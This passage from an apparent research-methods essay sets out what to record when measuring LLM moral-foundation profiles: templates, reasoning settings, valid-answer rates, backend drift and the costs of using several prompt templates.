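| Human comparison | group, items, coding, averages, distance formula and second-nearest group | the choice of sample or formula can change the label | no |

A date is useful even without a backend identifier. Michaelov and colleagues point out that readers can at least use the version and date to recognise when they should not assume the same behaviour.

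The reasoning entry should include the amount of reasoning used as well as the setting. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave 100 moral scenarios to five models with reasoning off or minimal, and again with reasoning on. With reasoning on, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used an average of 33 reasoning tokens per answer and Qwen3.5 used 2,639. Two papers that report "reasoning on" may therefore describe very different procedures. Turning reasoning on changed between 1% and 9% of a model's verdicts. If a provider doesn't let researchers choose a setting, they should record that instead of leaving the field blank.

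Madur also reports, in one sentence, that 2,963 of 3,000 requests produced a readable answer. *TaMPERing with Large Language Models* (2025), a guide for public administration research, explains that this matters because papers that don't describe how they parsed and cleaned replies hide how often the model failed to follow the instructions.

The record should also mention abandoned attempts. *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence* (2025) recommends summarizing the other prompts, models and settings that the researchers seriously tried. Without this summary, a reader can't tell whether a prompt template was planned or was chosen from ten because it gave the most quotable results. A preregistered plan partly serves the same purpose, and *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) provides a template for one.

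### The record for one published profile

Duan and colleagues' profile of text-davinci-003 is a good test because its authority score is almost two points lower than Park and colleagues found for the same model.

| Entry | What the study provides | What a reader still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Model | text-davinci-003 | |
| Dates | the paper's year, 2023 | a date for each run |
| Backend | Microsoft's Azure service, content moderation off | the configuration behind the service |
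| Template | one question per item, six numbered labels, "Answer" at the end | |
| Items and scoring | all 30 items, scores in percent | the conversion formula |
| Settings | temperature 1 | |
| Runs | ten answers per item | the reason why the figures fit three totals |
| Valid-answer rate | | the rate and the treatment of unscorable replies |
| Raw answers | means and standard deviations for five foundations | the answers to each item |
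| Spread across templates | one template | results for at least one more |
| Human comparison | one row labelled "Human" | the name of the group |

Readers can work out the conversion formula and the human group from the printed percentages, but not the valid-answer rate or the effect of the template.

The most useful addition would be the answers to individual items. Anyone could then compare the profile with Park and colleagues' public data using only the 15 relevance items, and see how much of the authority gap remains. To separate the effect of the template from that of the serving layer, someone would have had to send Park and colleagues' survey through Azure while the model was still online.

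By contrast, Nunes and colleagues published the data from their study of GPT-4 but not the five scores. Their profile is still easier to recover. If authors could provide only one of the two, stored answers would be more useful than a printed profile.

### Costs and objections

Using several templates need not cost more than using one. Fifty runs of the 30 scored MFQ items with a single template take 1,500 requests, and so do five runs with each of ten templates. Repeating the second design on three dates takes 4,500 requests, which would cost about $4.50 in total if each used 200 tokens at an assumed price of $5 per million. Reasoning can add far more. At the averages Madur measured and the same price, it would add less than $1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and about $59 for Qwen3.5. For open-weight models, Timoneda and Vallejo Vera put the rent of a suitable graphics processor at $0.50 to $1.50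 per hour. The time needed to write and check the templates and document the data is probably a greater burden than these expenses.

If a provider doesn't expose a backend identifier, a researcher can send a fixed set of control prompts at the beginning and end of each session and compare the answers. With 100 requests each time, a fall in a Yes rate from 30% to 14%, like the one Himmelreich saw, would be about 2.8 standard errors and easy to notice. A fall from 30% to 25% would be less than one standard error and would usually go unnoticed. Control prompts can therefore detect large shifts but can't prove that nothing changed.

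Published prompts can also end up in training data. A model might then repeat answers it has seen, or a developer might train it to give attractive ones. Most of this harm has probably already occurred for the MFQ-30, whose items have been public since 2008. The optional leakage item in *GUIDE-LLM* suggests rephrasing items or holding some material back. But the human averages were collected with the original wording, so answers to rephrased items are harder to compare with them. It is safer to keep the items and vary the text around them. Researchers can keep some of these templates private until they have collected the answers, then publish everything so that others can check the result.

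### One common template or several

The simplest way to make profiles comparable would be for every study to use the same template. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera propose a standard script for labelling texts, with fixed places for the task, the definition of each category, signs for and against it, and the answer format. A questionnaire could keep the fixed order of parts and the answer format, but not the signs. Experts can say which signs suggest that a speech belongs to a category, but a researcher who told a model which signs make a consideration "very relevant" to right and wrong would be supplying the values the questionnaire is supposed to measure.

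A shared template can also produce agreement without accuracy. Text-davinci-003 almost always chose the last political option, so if every team had listed "strongly conservative" last, every team would have called the model conservative. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera note that a perfectly stable measure can be systematically biased. In their example of a stable model, Gemma 4 scored 0.5128, 0.5124 and 0.5144 in three runs of one labelling task, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Sarkar found that the larger of two Mistral models was slightly more consistent than the smaller but identified less of the marked structure correctly (84% against 94%).

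If each team had to write several templates of its own, this would reveal some of the bias, but the teams' averages would still differ because their templates would. A third option is for all teams to use the same varied set of templates. The table compares the options for two teams that test an unchanged model with 50 runs each. It uses the same invented standard deviations as before, 0.5 points between templates and 0.3 between runs. "Error" is the typical distance from the average over all possible templates.

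| | Gap between the teams | Error of each team |
|---|---|---|
| One template each, different | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| One template, shared | 0.06 | 0.50 |
| Five templates each, different | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Five templates, shared | 0.06 | 0.23 |

When the two teams share a single template, their scores agree almost perfectly but remain as far from the overall average as before. Sharing five templates gives the same agreement with less than half the error, and also lets readers see how much the score depends on the template.

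The advantage depends on the templates being varied. Five templates that all list the labels in the same direction would share the bias from that direction, and the true error would be larger than 0.23. A useful set would include both directions of the answer scale, labels in words and in digits, and single items as well as the whole questionnaire. Researchers should publish the scores for each template as well as the average, because a model that can't follow one format will have a low valid-answer rate for that format.

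No template in the set would be the correct one. Himmelreich likewise says that none of his trolley prompts gives privileged access to what the model is disposed to answer. Getting the same answer from different prompts is evidence of a stable disposition, while disagreement between them is a finding to explain.

A shared set of templates would also become less useful as models learn it or stop supporting its settings. Replacing one template at a time would keep old and new profiles comparable, since most of the set would be the same in both.
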